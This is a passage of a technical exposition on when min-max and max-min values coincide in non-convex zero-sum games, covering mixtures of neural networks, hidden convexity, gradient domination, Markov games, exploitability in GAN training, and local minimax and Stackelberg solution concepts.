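In its solution, each player chooses at random from the whole interval, with probability (4/π)·arctan(√t) of choosing a number up to t. If one player does this, the expected value of f is 4/π, about 1.27, whatever the opponent chooses.

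A finite mixture can still come close to the best mixture. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the opponent has N options, and we draw k choices from the best mixture and play them with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this does worse than the best mixture by more than ε against a particular option is at most exp(−2kε²). If N·exp(−2kε²) is below 1, some set of k choices does at most ε worse than the best mixture against all N options. Against a million options, with ε = 0.05, about 2,800 choices suffice. For an opponent who chooses network weights, N would be the number of grid points needed to cover the weight space. N grows exponentially with the number of weights, so this bound on k grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

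### A game with no value even with mixtures

Glicksberg's theorem can fail when the payoff jumps. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which each player chooses a number in [0, 1] and the payoff is

- −1 if x is above y by less than 1/2,
- 0 if x = y or x = y + 1/2,
- 1 in every other case.

When both players may randomise, the min-max value is 3/7 and the max-min value is 1/3. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) lists mixtures that guarantee these values. The max player guarantees a payoff of at least 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The min player keeps the payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

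Neither player can do better when moving first. Suppose the max player goes first and puts total probability a on numbers below 1/2. If a is at most 1/3, the min player replies with x = 1, which loses only to numbers below 1/2, so the payoff is at most a. If a is more than 1/3, the min player chooses x just below 1/2, close enough to beat nearly all of that probability, and the payoff is about 1 − 2a, which is less than 1/3.

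If the min player goes first, the max player considers replying with 0, a number just below 1/2, or 1. Against any mixture, the average of these replies' payoffs, weighted 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 respectively, is at least 3/7 or as close to it as the max player likes, so one of the replies must give at least that much. In both orders, the second mover benefits because they can get closer to 1/2 from below than the first mover did.

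The payoff is 0 on the line x = y, −1 on one side of it and 1 on the other, so f is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. Changing the payoff to 1 on both boundary lines would make f upper semicontinuous and give the game a value. Aspect and Ewerhart found that moving one of the lines also gives the game a value, which is 1/3 if the 1/2 in the rule becomes slightly larger and 1/2 if it becomes slightly smaller.

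Restricting the players to a grid hides the problem, since every finite game has a mixed value. With an even number of equal steps between 0 and 1, the value is 2/5 however fine the grid is. With an odd number it is 3/7, and adjusting the payoff slightly in the max player's favour makes it 1/2, which is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7. A computation on a grid can converge to a value that the original game doesn't have. Unlike ordinary training losses, a classifier's error count is discontinuous, because it jumps when an example crosses the decision boundary.

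### Teams that cannot share a coin

Randomising also fails to close the gap if a player consists of several parts that must randomise separately. In *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, Schulman and Vazirani (2017) study two teams of k members, where teammates receive the same payoff but randomise their actions independently of each other.

In the main example, each team member picks 0 or 1. A unanimous team beats one that is not unanimous. If both teams are unanimous, they play matching pennies, and if neither is, the payoff is 0. A team that shares a coin can choose all 0s or all 1s with equal probability, and the value is then 0. If a team of two moves first without a shared coin, at least one of its two unanimous outcomes has probability at most 1/4. The opponents can all pick the answer that loses only to that outcome, so they win with probability at least 3/4. The expected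 payoff is therefore 1/2 if the min team moves first and −1/2 if the max team does, a gap of 1.

For teams of k members with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, Schulman and Vazirani proved that the largest possible gap is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)). This is 0 for one member, 1 for two and 1.5 for three. As k grows, it approaches 2, the upper limit for payoffs in this range. They divide the gap into the same two parts as above, one for each team's inability to coordinate.

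The convexity argument fails because team members who randomise independently cannot produce the average of "everyone plays 0" and "everyone plays 1". As a function of the members' separate probabilities, the payoff contains products such as p₁p₂, much as the two-weight network's loss contains ab. A training method that randomises each weight of a network independently has the same limitation.

### Storing and finding a mixture of networks

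A player who mixes over n networks has to train and store all n of them, unless one larger network can stand in for the mixture. If both players do this, each training step has to consider n² pairs, or 100 pairs for ten generators and ten discriminators. *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games* (2022) identifies the amount of computation required as the obstacle to using such methods for GANs, despite their stronger guarantees.

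Population methods build the mixture one member at a time. Each player keeps a list of choices, the method solves the small game between the two lists, and each player adds a best response to the opponent's current mixture. In (x − y)², suppose both lists start with 0 alone. The max player adds 1, and then the min player does too. Both now play 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the min player's best response is 1/2. Adding 1/2 lowers the value to 1/4, and neither player can then improve. Kubíček and colleagues point out that in large games each best response takes a full training run, and that these methods typically need hundreds of best responses.

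Particle methods fix the number of choices and move them all at once. Each particle has a position, such as a setting of the weights, and a probability. The min player's particles take small steps that reduce the average payoff against the max player's particles, while the max player's particles take small steps that increase it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that if the probabilities stay equal, the particles may collapse to a point that isn't a solution. For instance, if the payoff is (x − y)² and all the particles are at 1/2, every slope is zero and no particle moves, though the max player could gain 1/4 by going to either end.

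They propose two remedies. One adds random noise to every step. If the process settles, it settles near a solution. Less noise brings it nearer but may slow it down or stop it from settling. The other remedy also updates the probabilities. It multiplies each one by exp(−η × the particle's average payoff) for the min player, or exp(+η × the average payoff) for the max player, where η is a small constant, and then rescales them to add up to 1. Probability can then move directly from a bad particle to a distant good one.

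The guarantees for these methods are limited. *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Wang and Chizat, 2022) proves that a version with adjustable probabilities converges exponentially fast to an exact solution, but only if it starts close to a solution and non-degeneracy conditions hold. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) gives explicit rates for the noisy version with finitely many particles, but for payoffs that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, which have a pure saddle point anyway.

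A single network can also generate the mixture. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples step by step and can represent distributions with several separate peaks. It measures exploitability, the total that the players could gain by each switching to a best response, which is zero only at a solution. In a game where guards patrol a forest against illegal loggers, the method reduced exploitability by 35.6% on average compared with the strongest alternative. With three guards and three loggers in one forest, exploitability fell from 500 to 301, but with five of each in another, it fell only from 566 to 528. These exploitability values may be too low, because the search for best responses can miss the best one. The choices in the experiments have at most 30 coordinates, whereas a generator can have millions of weights.

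## Which non-convex games have equal values all the same?

Because the min-max and max-min values depend only on which models the players can reach, a game that is non-convex in the weights can still have equal values. Consider the payoff

g(u, v) = u² − 2uv − v²,

where the min player chooses u, the max player chooses v, and both can be any real number. This payoff is convex in u and concave in v. If the min player goes first, the best response is v = −u, which makes the payoff 2u², so the min player chooses u = 0. If the max player goes first, the best response is u = v, which makes the payoff −2v², so the max player chooses v = 0. Both values are 0.

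Now let the players choose x and y instead, with u = x³ and v = y³. When y = 1, the payoff is x⁶ − 2x³ − 1, which curves downwards for x between 0 and about 0.74, so the game is no longer convex in x. It isn't concave in y either. But every real number is the cube of exactly one real number, so the players have the same options as before and both values are still 0.

Cubing preserves order, so this payoff is still quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y, as Sion's theorem requires. It no longer meets both conditions if each player has a two-weight network, with u = ab and v = cd. When v = 1, the payoff is the earlier loss (ab − 1)² minus 2, which is not quasi-convex. Both values are still 0, because ab and cd can each be any real number. Researchers call this structure hidden convexity, meaning that the payoff is convex-concave in the models but not in the weights.

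Hidden convexity of the payoff does not guarantee equal values if a player can reach too few models. Suppose the min player can only choose x = −1 or x = 1, so u is also −1 or 1. If the min player goes first, the payoff is 2u² = 2 for either choice. If the max player goes first, the min player picks the sign of u that makes the payoff 1 − 2|v| − v², whose maximum is 1, at v = 0. The gap is therefore 1, although g has not changed.

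### A larger network can replace a mixture

In the original GAN, the payoff is the average of log D over real images plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated images, where D is the discriminator's estimate that an image is real. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this payoff is concave in the function D and linear in the distribution of generated images. Two discriminators are averaged by averaging their outputs on each image. Averaging two generators means choosing one at random, with equal probability, to produce each image, rather than blending their images.

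The difficulty is that the models a network of fixed size can represent need not form a convex set. For example, a single hidden unit can produce max(0, t) or max(0, −t), but producing their average, |t|/2, requires two. Gidel and colleagues use this observation to prove an approximate minimax theorem in three steps.

1. *Find a solution among averages.* Let each player choose any average of the models that its network can represent. These enlarged sets are convex. If the original sets of models are compact, Sion's theorem shows that the enlarged game has equal values. Its solution may require averages of infinitely many networks.

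2. *Use fewer networks.* Draw K networks at random from each ideal average and weight them equally. By the same sampling argument that bounded the size of a mixture, some draw comes within ε of the value if K is about (4D²/ε²)·p·ln(4LR√p/ε). Here p is the number of weights in a network, R bounds the size of each weight, D is the most that one player can change the payoff, and L bounds how fast the payoff changes with the weights.

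3. *Build one network that does the same.* For functions, place the K networks side by side, divide their last layers by K and add the outputs. This works exactly and takes Kp weights. For generators that turn a random number between 0 and 1 into an image, cut that interval into K equal pieces. When the number falls in piece k, the large network stretches the piece to full length and runs generator k. The output would have to jump between pieces, which a continuous network can only imitate with a steep ramp, so a small error remains.

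The theorem concerns a pair of large networks (x\*, y\*) with p weights each. It states that such a pair exists with

max over small y of f(x\*, y) − min over small x of f(x, y\*) ≤ ε,

apart from the error due to the ramps. "Small" refers to networks with about

(ε/2D)·√(p / ln(4LR√p/ε))

weights. The solution is approximate because the players may still have up to ε to gain in total. It has limited capacity because the theorem counts only gains from switching to a much smaller network. An opponent with p weights may gain more, so the theorem does not bound the gap in a game where all the networks have the same size.

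The required network sizes are far from practical. With D = L = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, two networks with a billion weights each are safe only against networks with about 420 weights. To be safe against networks with a million weights, they would need about nine quadrillion each. If a player chooses distributions, the proof also requires the small networks' weights to be much closer to 0 than R. These bounds cover the worst case, and Gidel and colleagues expect far smaller mixtures to suffice in practice. In a Wasserstein GAN, the payoff is the discriminator's average output on real images minus its average on generated ones. A constant discriminator gets 0 against every generator, so one discriminator is enough if the value of the game is 0.

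The theorem requires the payoff to be linear in both players' models. Wasserstein GANs meet this condition, but the original GAN does not, because its payoff contains a logarithm. The generators must also be ReLU networks, which are built from the function max(0, t), and must take a single random number as input, whereas practical generators take many. Gidel and colleagues think the proof could cover other activation functions with a bit more work, but that allowing more inputs would be very challenging.

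They also tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders with equal armies divide their troops among battlefields and try to win as many as possible. The experiment used three battlefields and a smoothed payoff. Each player had a generator with four hidden layers of 16 units and 16 random inputs, more inputs than the theorem allows. They trained both generators by gradient descent-ascent (GDA), which moves the min player down the slope of f and the max player up it. To test a player, they sampled 5,000 of its allocations and searched for the best reply to them. Averaged over 40 runs, the gain from that reply shrank during training. The players learned to avoid both splitting their troops evenly and putting them all on one battlefield, since an opponent who concentrates on two battlefields beats either strategy.

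The theorem proves that a good pair exists but not that any training method finds it, so it does not predict this success. However, its idea that large networks represent nearly convex sets of models also helps explain why the duality gap in constrained training can be small.

### When every stationary point is a best response

Hidden convexity does not prevent gradient training from getting stuck. The payoff (x³ − 1)² − (y³ − 1)² has a saddle point at (1, 1). But both players' gradients are also zero at (0, 0), because x³ and y³ have zero slope there, so training that starts at (0, 0) never moves. The min player could still lower the payoff from 0 to −1 by switching to x = 1.

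Suppose that for every fixed y, any x where f has zero slope in x is a global minimum, and that for every fixed x, any y where f has zero slope in y is a global maximum. If both slopes are zero at (x₀, y₀), then x₀ and y₀ are best responses to each other. So (x₀, y₀) is a saddle point, and the min-max and max-min values are equal.

Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, use a version of this condition that also controls the speed of training. It requires positive constants μ₁ and μ₂ such that, at every pair (x, y),

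‖∇ₓf‖² ≥ 2μ₁ [f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)],

‖∇ᵧf‖² ≥ 2μ₂ [max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)].

Each left side is the squared norm of the gradient in one player's variables, and each bracket is how much that player could gain by switching to a best response. The gradient must therefore be large whenever the player could gain a lot. This is the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, also called two-sided gradient domination.

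The argument about stationary points doesn't show that one exists, and Yang and colleagues assume that the game has a saddle point. But the inequalities are enough to rule out a gap if f is smooth, both players can choose any point in space, and best responses always exist. Let m be the max-min value, and let F(x) again be the highest payoff the max player can get against x. The slope of F at x equals the slope of f in x at a best response y, so

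‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ₁ [F(x) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)] ≥ 2μ₁ [F(x) − m].

The last step holds because no y guarantees the max player more than m. If there were a gap δ > 0, F(x) − m would be at least δ everywhere. The steepness of F would then be at least √(2μ₁δ) everywhere, so moving downhill would lower F without limit. But F cannot fall below m, so there is no gap.

Yang and colleagues give the example

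f(x, y) = x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y.

The function is not convex in x, because it curves downwards at x = π/2 when sin²y = 1. It isn't concave in y either. But its slope in x is 2x + 3 sin²y sin 2x, which is zero only at x = 0, because the linear term is larger in size than the sine term whenever they have opposite signs. Similarly, the slope in y is zero only at y = 0. The only saddle point is (0, 0), where the payoff is 0.

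With one variable per player, this example is still quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y. Gradient domination covers more games when a player has several variables. The function (x₂ + x₁²)² satisfies the min player's inequality with μ₁ = 2, but the set of points where it is at most 1 is a curved band around a parabola. This band is not convex, so Sion's theorem doesn't apply to a payoff with this shape.

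Under the two-sided condition, Yang and colleagues prove that alternating GDA, in which the players take turns updating, converges to a saddle point. With suitable step sizes, the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, though the guaranteed proportion can be tiny. For the example above, their formula guarantees only that the error halves within about a billion steps.

The players' opposed goals matter here too, because all saddle points of a zero-sum game have the same value. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, extend the condition to games with any number of players and any goals. Stationary points are still equilibria in these games, but some equilibria can be worse than others for everyone. For example, if two players both want to minimise (x₁ − 1)²(x₂ + 1)² + (x₁ + 1)²(x₂ − 1)², neither gains by moving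 alone from (0, 0), where the function equals 2, even though it equals 0 at (1, 1).

Ordinary neural networks do not satisfy gradient domination everywhere. The loss (ab − 1)² has zero slope at a = b = 0, where the loss is 1, although its minimum is 0. Deeper networks without bias terms have the same problem when all their weights are 0, provided that each unit outputs 0 for an input of 0.

### A penalty on one player can be enough

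Gradient domination for both players is sufficient for equal values but not necessary. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Minimax Theorems for Possibly Nonconvex Functions*, study payoffs of the form

f(x, y) = J(x + y) − (L/2)‖y‖²,

where J may have many valleys. They assume that J grows without limit far from the origin and that its slope changes at a rate of at most L. The min player can choose any point in space, and the max player chooses from a closed convex set. Under these conditions the game has a saddle point. The max player chooses the allowed y closest to 0, and the min player chooses the x that brings x + y to the lowest point of J.

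The payoff is non-convex in x, but the penalty makes it concave in y because J never curves upwards by more than L. In the worked example, J follows a sine curve between −π and π and rises along parabolas outside that interval. The saddle point is (−π/2, 0) and the value is −1. A further theorem requires J to have a lowest point instead of meeting the growth condition, so it also applies to the game sin(x + y), whose gap was 2, after subtracting y²/2 from the payoff. Both values are then −1.

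Whether the two values are equal depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is cy²/2 with c between 0 and 1. The max-min value is still −1, because the max player can choose y = 0 and the min player can always bring the sine down to −1. If the min player goes first, only x = −π/2 and its repeats every 2π could hold the payoff to −1. But the max player can then gain by moving slightly away from y = 0, because the sine rises faster than the penalty. The min-max value is therefore above −1 for every c in this range, so the two values differ.

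This result depends on the min player being able to cancel any choice of y by shifting x. A classifier cannot cancel an attack like this because its weights are not added to the attacker's changes to an image. Penalising those changes can still make the payoff concave for the attacker, but the rest of the proof does not apply.

### Games played over many steps

In a zero-sum Markov game, two players act repeatedly in an environment that moves between states. Their actions determine the current reward and the probability of each next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the payoff is the total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each step.

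The payoff is generally non-convex in the policies because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of earlier probabilities. Suppose the max player gets 1 for going right twice and 0 otherwise, and goes right with probability p the first time and q the second time. Without discounting, the expected payoff is pq. This is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), but only 1/4 at their midpoint, which is below the average of 1/2, so the payoff isn't concave.

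Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that discounted two-player zero-sum stochastic games have equal min-max and max-min values, even though they are non-convex. His proof starts with a guess at the value of every state. These guesses turn each state into a payoff table, in which each entry is the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state. By von Neumann's theorem, each table has a value when the players may randomise, and these values replace the guesses. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which is less than 1, so the guesses converge. The players' optimal mixed strategies in the limiting tables are optimal policies for the whole game.

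Hidden convexity can also make the two values equal. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it leads to each state and takes each action there. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) sets out the standard facts that the payoff is linear in this measure, that the possible measures form a convex set, and that dividing the frequency of an action by the frequency of its state recovers the policy. In the example, the relevant frequencies are p and pq. Averaging them over the two policies gives p = 1/2 and pq = 1/2, so q = 1. This policy goes right half the time at first and always after that, and it earns the missing 1/2.

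Sion's theorem still doesn't apply directly, because one player's policy affects which states the other visits and therefore which occupancy measures the other can reach. This matters for convex Markov games, which *Convex Markov Games* (2024) introduced. In these games, each player's payoff can be any continuous function that is concave in that player's own occupancy measure, such as one that rewards visiting many different states or imitating an expert. Shapley's argument fails here because such a payoff need not be a sum of rewards for separate steps, so individual states no longer have values.

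*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of gradient domination for both players' policies if the game can start in any state. When the payoff is smooth, this gives a short proof that a saddle point exists. Suppose both players take a gradient step and then return to the nearest valid policies. This is a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair of policies unchanged. At that pair, neither player can improve to first order by changing only their own policy. By gradient domination, neither can improve at all, so the pair is a saddle point.

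The main result of Kalogiannis and colleagues is that gradient methods can find an approximate solution. They add a small penalty that makes one player's best response unique and keeps it from changing abruptly when the opponent's policy changes. If the max player takes many steps for each step of the min player, the number of iterations needed to bring the error below ε grows at most like 1/ε^5.5. If the players alternate single steps, it grows at most like 1/ε⁶, so halving the error can take 64 times as many iterations. The bounds also worsen when some states are unlikely starting points or γ is close to 1.

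They tested both methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a fourth, useless action, where the players remember the previous round. Over 100 random starts, exploitability fell to a small positive level. A larger penalty made training faster but left the final policies easier to exploit. These policies were tables with a separate probability for every action in every state. Computing the policy with a neural network adds another source of non-convexity, and the network may not be able to represent every policy that a table can. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) widens the class of games by letting a payoff depend jointly on several players' occupancy measures.

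### Very wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove a convergence result for players that are neural networks by connecting hidden convexity to gradient domination. Their argument uses the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If its smallest singular value σ is above 0, a small change in the weights can move the outputs in any direction, so the slope in the weights is zero only where the slope in the outputs is zero. If the payoff is also strongly convex in the outputs, curving upwards at a rate of at least μ, it satisfies gradient domination in the weights with constant μσ². In the two-weight network, σ = √(a² + b²), which is zero only at a = b = 0, where training can get stuck.

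A wide network with random initial weights very probably starts with σ well above 0. The proof then shows that alternating GDA travels too short a distance for σ to get close to 0. With high probability, training converges exponentially fast to a saddle point. The conditions are:

- Each player is a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.
- The payoff consists of a strongly convex loss on the min player's outputs, minus a strongly convex loss on the max player's outputs, plus a term linear in each player's outputs.
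- The training inputs are varied enough, and the initial weights are random with suitably small variances.
- The game has a saddle point.
- The number of hidden units is at least of order μ²n³/d, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs to the network.

A standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, which makes n³/d about 280 billion before μ and the other constants are included. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that a width proportional to n is enough in ordinary minimisation, and that their proof requires the networks to start fairly close to a solution. The result is therefore of little use for understanding training that starts far from one.

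The alternating updates and random initial weights resemble common practice, but practical networks have many layers of modest width. GANs also do not have the assumed payoff form. The discriminator takes the generator's output as its input, so the term linking the two players is generally not linear in that output, however wide the networks are.

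## What counts as a solution when the order matters?

A game with a gap has no saddle point, so its players need another target. If the min player really does move first, the natural target is a sequential solution, which pairs a best first move x\* with a best response y\* to it. In symbols,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′) for all x and all y.

For a saddle point, the right-hand side would be f(x, y\*), the payoff if the min player moved to x and the max player stayed at y\*. Here the max player responds to x, which cannot lower the payoff, so every saddle point is also a sequential solution. Game theorists call a sequential solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, and Jin and colleagues call it a global minimax point.

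If f is continuous and both players' sets are compact, a sequential solution always exists, even without convexity. Under these conditions, a small change in x changes f(x, y) only slightly, whatever y is, so F(x), the highest payoff against x, also changes only slightly. F is therefore continuous and has a minimum at some x\*, and f(x\*, y) has a maximum at some y\*.

The game (x − y)² on [0, 1] has no saddle point, but when the min player moves first it has two sequential solutions, (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), both with payoff 1/4. At (1/2, 1), the min player could lower the payoff to 0 by moving to x = 1, but only if the max player stayed at 1. A max player who saw the move would switch to 0 and get 1. If the max player moves first, the solutions are all the pairs with x = y, and the payoff is 0. So to interpret a sequential solution, we need to know who moves first and whether the other player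 can respond.

### Exploitability cannot fall below the gap

At a pair (x, y), the max player could gain F(x) − f(x, y) by switching to a best response, and the min player could gain f(x, y) − G(y), where G(y) is the lowest payoff against y. Exploitability is the sum of the two gains, so f(x, y) cancels:

exploitability = F(x) − G(y).

F(x) is at least the min-max value for every x, and G(y) is at most the max-min value for every y. The smallest possible exploitability is therefore the gap, and a pair reaches it only if x and y are both best first moves. If the gap is positive, no amount of training can bring the exploitability of a single pair of networks to zero.

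GAN researchers use exploitability to monitor training, because a GAN's loss curves are a poor guide to its progress. They usually call it the duality gap, although it measures a pair of networks rather than the game itself. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) note in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* that it works for any GAN payoff and needs neither labelled data nor a pretrained model.

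Exploitability can't fall below the gap between the min-max and max-min values, which makes it harder to interpret. If it levels off at 0.3, the networks may have stopped improving too early, or the gap may be 0.3. To tell which, we need the min-max and max-min values, which are usually unknown. A fall in exploitability is still informative, since the gap cancels when we compare two pairs. But in the game sin(x + y), exploitability is exactly 2 at every pair, so we can't use it to distinguish one pair from another.

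A sequential solution need not have low exploitability. In the game xy on [−1, 1], (0, 1) is a sequential solution because every y is a best response to the best first move, x = 0. Its exploitability is 1, because a min player who knew that y = 1 could lower the value from 0 to −1 by choosing x = −1. For someone who only wants a good x, F(x) is the only relevant measure.

Sidheekh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a GAN. They trained it for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, until it produced realistic images. They then kept the discriminator fixed and continued to train only the generator. The generator's loss fell, so the two networks had not been at a saddle point. But the images became worse, because the generator had learned to exploit that particular discriminator.

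Their alternative measure lets the discriminator respond, but charges it for moving. It replaces the payoff f(x, y) with

f_λ(x, y) = max over y′ of [f(x, y′) − λ × (distance from y to y′)²],

where, for a GAN, the distance is between the discriminators' outputs and not their weights. A saddle point of f_λ is a proximal equilibrium, a concept that Farnia and Ozdaglar introduced in 2020. If λ is very large, the discriminator can hardly move, and a proximal equilibrium is an ordinary saddle point. If λ is 0, it moves freely, and a proximal equilibrium is a sequential solution. The proximal duality gap, Sidheekh and colleagues' measure, is F(x) minus the lowest value of f_λ against y, and it is zero at a proximal equilibrium. With λ = 0 it reduces to F(x) minus the min-max value, which is how far the generator is from the best first move.

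All these measures require a search for best responses, and a local search can miss them. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) gives a two-variable example in which both slopes are zero at the origin and both curvatures are 2. The maximising player is therefore at a local minimum. A search that follows the slope from there never moves and estimates the exploitability as 0.00. Shifting the starting point slightly before searching raises the estimate to 49.217.

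### A local version of the sequential solution

Jin and colleagues note that finding a sequential solution is NP-hard in general, so they look for a definition that depends only on nearby points. At a local saddle point, neither player gains from a small move while the other stays put. This is the obvious local definition, but it ignores the order of play, and some functions, such as sin(x + y), have no such point.

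Their replacement is the local minimax point. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if there is a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to 0 as δ does, such that for every small enough δ,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y\* of f(x, y′)

for all x within δ of x\* and all y within δ of y\*. The first inequality says that y\* is a local best response. The second says that if the min player moves by at most δ, the max player can bring the payoff back to at least its old level by moving at most h(δ).

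Whether a point is a solution shouldn't depend on the units, but it would if we used δ for both players. Take f(x, y) = −x² + xy/5 at the origin. If the min player moves to x, the payoff falls to −x², and the max player has to move to 5x to bring it back to 0. The origin therefore fails the test with h(δ) = δ but passes with h(δ) = 5δ. If we measured y in units five times as large, the response would be as long as the move, and the origin would pass with h(δ) = δ. The definition therefore allows any ratio between the two distances and only requires the response to become arbitrarily short as the move does.

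Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, because the max player there doesn't have to respond at all.

### Testing a point with derivatives

If neither player is at the edge of their set, both slopes must be zero at a local minimax point. For y, this is the usual condition for a local maximum. For x, suppose the slope were not zero and the min player took a short step downhill. The max player's response must also be short, so it hardly changes the slope in x. It also can't raise the payoff at x\*, because y\* is already a local best response there. The payoff would therefore fall, which the definition rules out.

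The second-order conditions are where the order of play matters. Suppose each player has one variable. Let A be the curvature in x, B the curvature in y, and C the mixed derivative, which measures how the slope in one variable changes with the other. If the min player moves by u and the max player by v, the payoff changes by about

½Au² + Cuv + ½Bv².

If B is negative, the max player's best response is v = −(C/B)u. Substituting it gives

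½(A − C²/B)u².

A point with zero slopes is a local minimax point if B < 0 and A − C²/B > 0. Conversely, every local minimax point away from the edges has B ≤ 0, and if B < 0 it also has A − C²/B ≥ 0. With several variables, A, B and C are matrices and the expression becomes A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ, the Schur complement of B.

The Schur complement is the curvature the min player faces when the max player responds, and A is the curvature when the max player doesn't move. Since B is negative, −C²/B is never negative, so the response can only add curvature. A local minimax point can therefore have negative A if the players' choices interact strongly enough, whereas a local saddle point needs A ≥ 0.

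Jin and colleagues illustrate this with

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y².

Both slopes are zero at the origin, A and B are −2, and C is 5. With y fixed at 0 the payoff is −x², so the min player gains by moving in either direction, and the origin isn't a local saddle point. But the max player's best response to x is y = 2.5x, and substituting it gives

F(x) = −x² + 12.5x² − 6.25x² = 5.25x².

This agrees with the Schur complement, −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, because the payoff changes by half the curvature times x². F is lowest at x = 0, so the origin is a sequential solution for the whole game, with value 0.

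If the max player goes first, the min player can answer any y with a very large x, and the term −x² makes the payoff arbitrarily low. The max-min value is therefore −∞, so the gap is infinite, and so is the exploitability of every pair. Limiting both variables to [−1, 1] leaves the min-max value at 0 and raises the max-min value to −1. The origin is still a sequential solution, and its exploitability equals the gap, which is now 1.

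The proximal equilibrium shows how freely the max player must be able to respond for this solution to hold. Suppose the max player's payoff is reduced by λ times the square of the distance it moves. After the min player moves to x, the max player's best payoff is then 25x²/(4 + 4λ) − x². This is never negative exactly when λ is at most 5.25, so the origin is a proximal equilibrium exactly for those values of λ.

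### Global solutions that are not local ones

In ordinary minimisation, the global minimum is always a local minimum too. Sequential solutions don't behave this way. Jin and colleagues' example is

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y,

with x in [−1, 1] and y in [−2π, 2π]. At x = 0 the payoff is −cos y, and the max player can get 1 at either y = π or y = −π. If the min player moves right, the payoff near y = π rises, and if the min player moves left, the payoff near y = −π rises. F therefore has a V-shaped minimum at x = 0, and the sequential solutions are (0, π) and (0, −π).

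But the slope in x at (0, π) is 0.2π, about 0.63, so this solution isn't even a stationary point. If the min player considered only nearby points, it would move left. The choice x = 0 is right only because the max player could respond by jumping to the other peak, about 2π away, and a local definition excludes such a jump.

A min player who follows the slope to the left edge ends up at x = −1, where the max player's local best response is y ≈ 2.94. This pair is a local saddle point on the restricted sets, with a payoff of 0.39. But if the max player then searches the whole interval, the payoff rises to 1.65, the highest value F takes anywhere, so x = −1 is the worst first move the min player can make.

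Some games have no local minimax point, even on compact sets. In the game y² − 2xy on [−1, 1], the payoff curves upwards in y, so a local best response has to be y = 1 or y = −1. At y = 1 the payoff is 1 − 2x, and the min player can lower it by increasing x until x = 1, where y = 1 stops being a local best response. The same happens in the other direction at y = −1. The best first move is still x = 0, because it minimizes the worst-case payoff F(x) = 1 + 2|x|.

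Both examples depend on a best response that jumps. Jin and colleagues prove that a global solution is also a local one if every local maximum in y is a global maximum and f is strongly concave in y near those maxima. Strong concavity in y everywhere is enough. A neural-network discriminator or attacker generally doesn't satisfy this condition.

### Other local definitions

Yuri Evtushenko proposed an earlier definition in 1974, under which a point qualifies if it is a sequential solution of the game restricted to some neighbourhood of that point. This keeps the order of play, which a local saddle point ignores, but the neighbourhood can be large. Jin and colleagues point out that (0, −π) qualifies in the cosine game if y may range over [−2π, 2π], because that neighbourhood includes the other peak. It doesn't qualify if y must stay in [−2π, 0]. Whether it is a "local" solution therefore depends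 on payoffs far away. Requiring h(δ) to shrink to 0 removes this dependence. Every local minimax point satisfies Evtushenko's definition, but some points that satisfy his definition are not local minimax points.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) introduced the differential Stackelberg equilibrium in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, at about the same time as Jin and colleagues developed their definition. It requires the second mover's best response to be a smooth function r(x) near the solution, and the first mover's cost along that function to have zero slope and positive curvature. These conditions can be checked by calculating derivatives. The definition also works when the two players have different cost functions. Fiez and colleagues say many adversarial methods need this because designers add penalties or adjustments to one player's objective.

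In a smooth zero-sum game, the definition is equivalent to B < 0 and A − C²/B > 0, so it excludes solutions where the curvature in y is zero. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the example −x² + 2xy. The origin is a local minimax point of this game because the max player can answer any x with y = x/2, which brings the payoff back to 0. The definition excludes this point because B = 0.

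Second derivatives alone can't always identify such points. If we add y⁴ to that payoff, all the second derivatives at the origin stay the same, but y = 0 becomes a minimum for the max player, so the origin is no longer a solution. Hu and Simchi-Levi therefore also compare values of the payoff directly.

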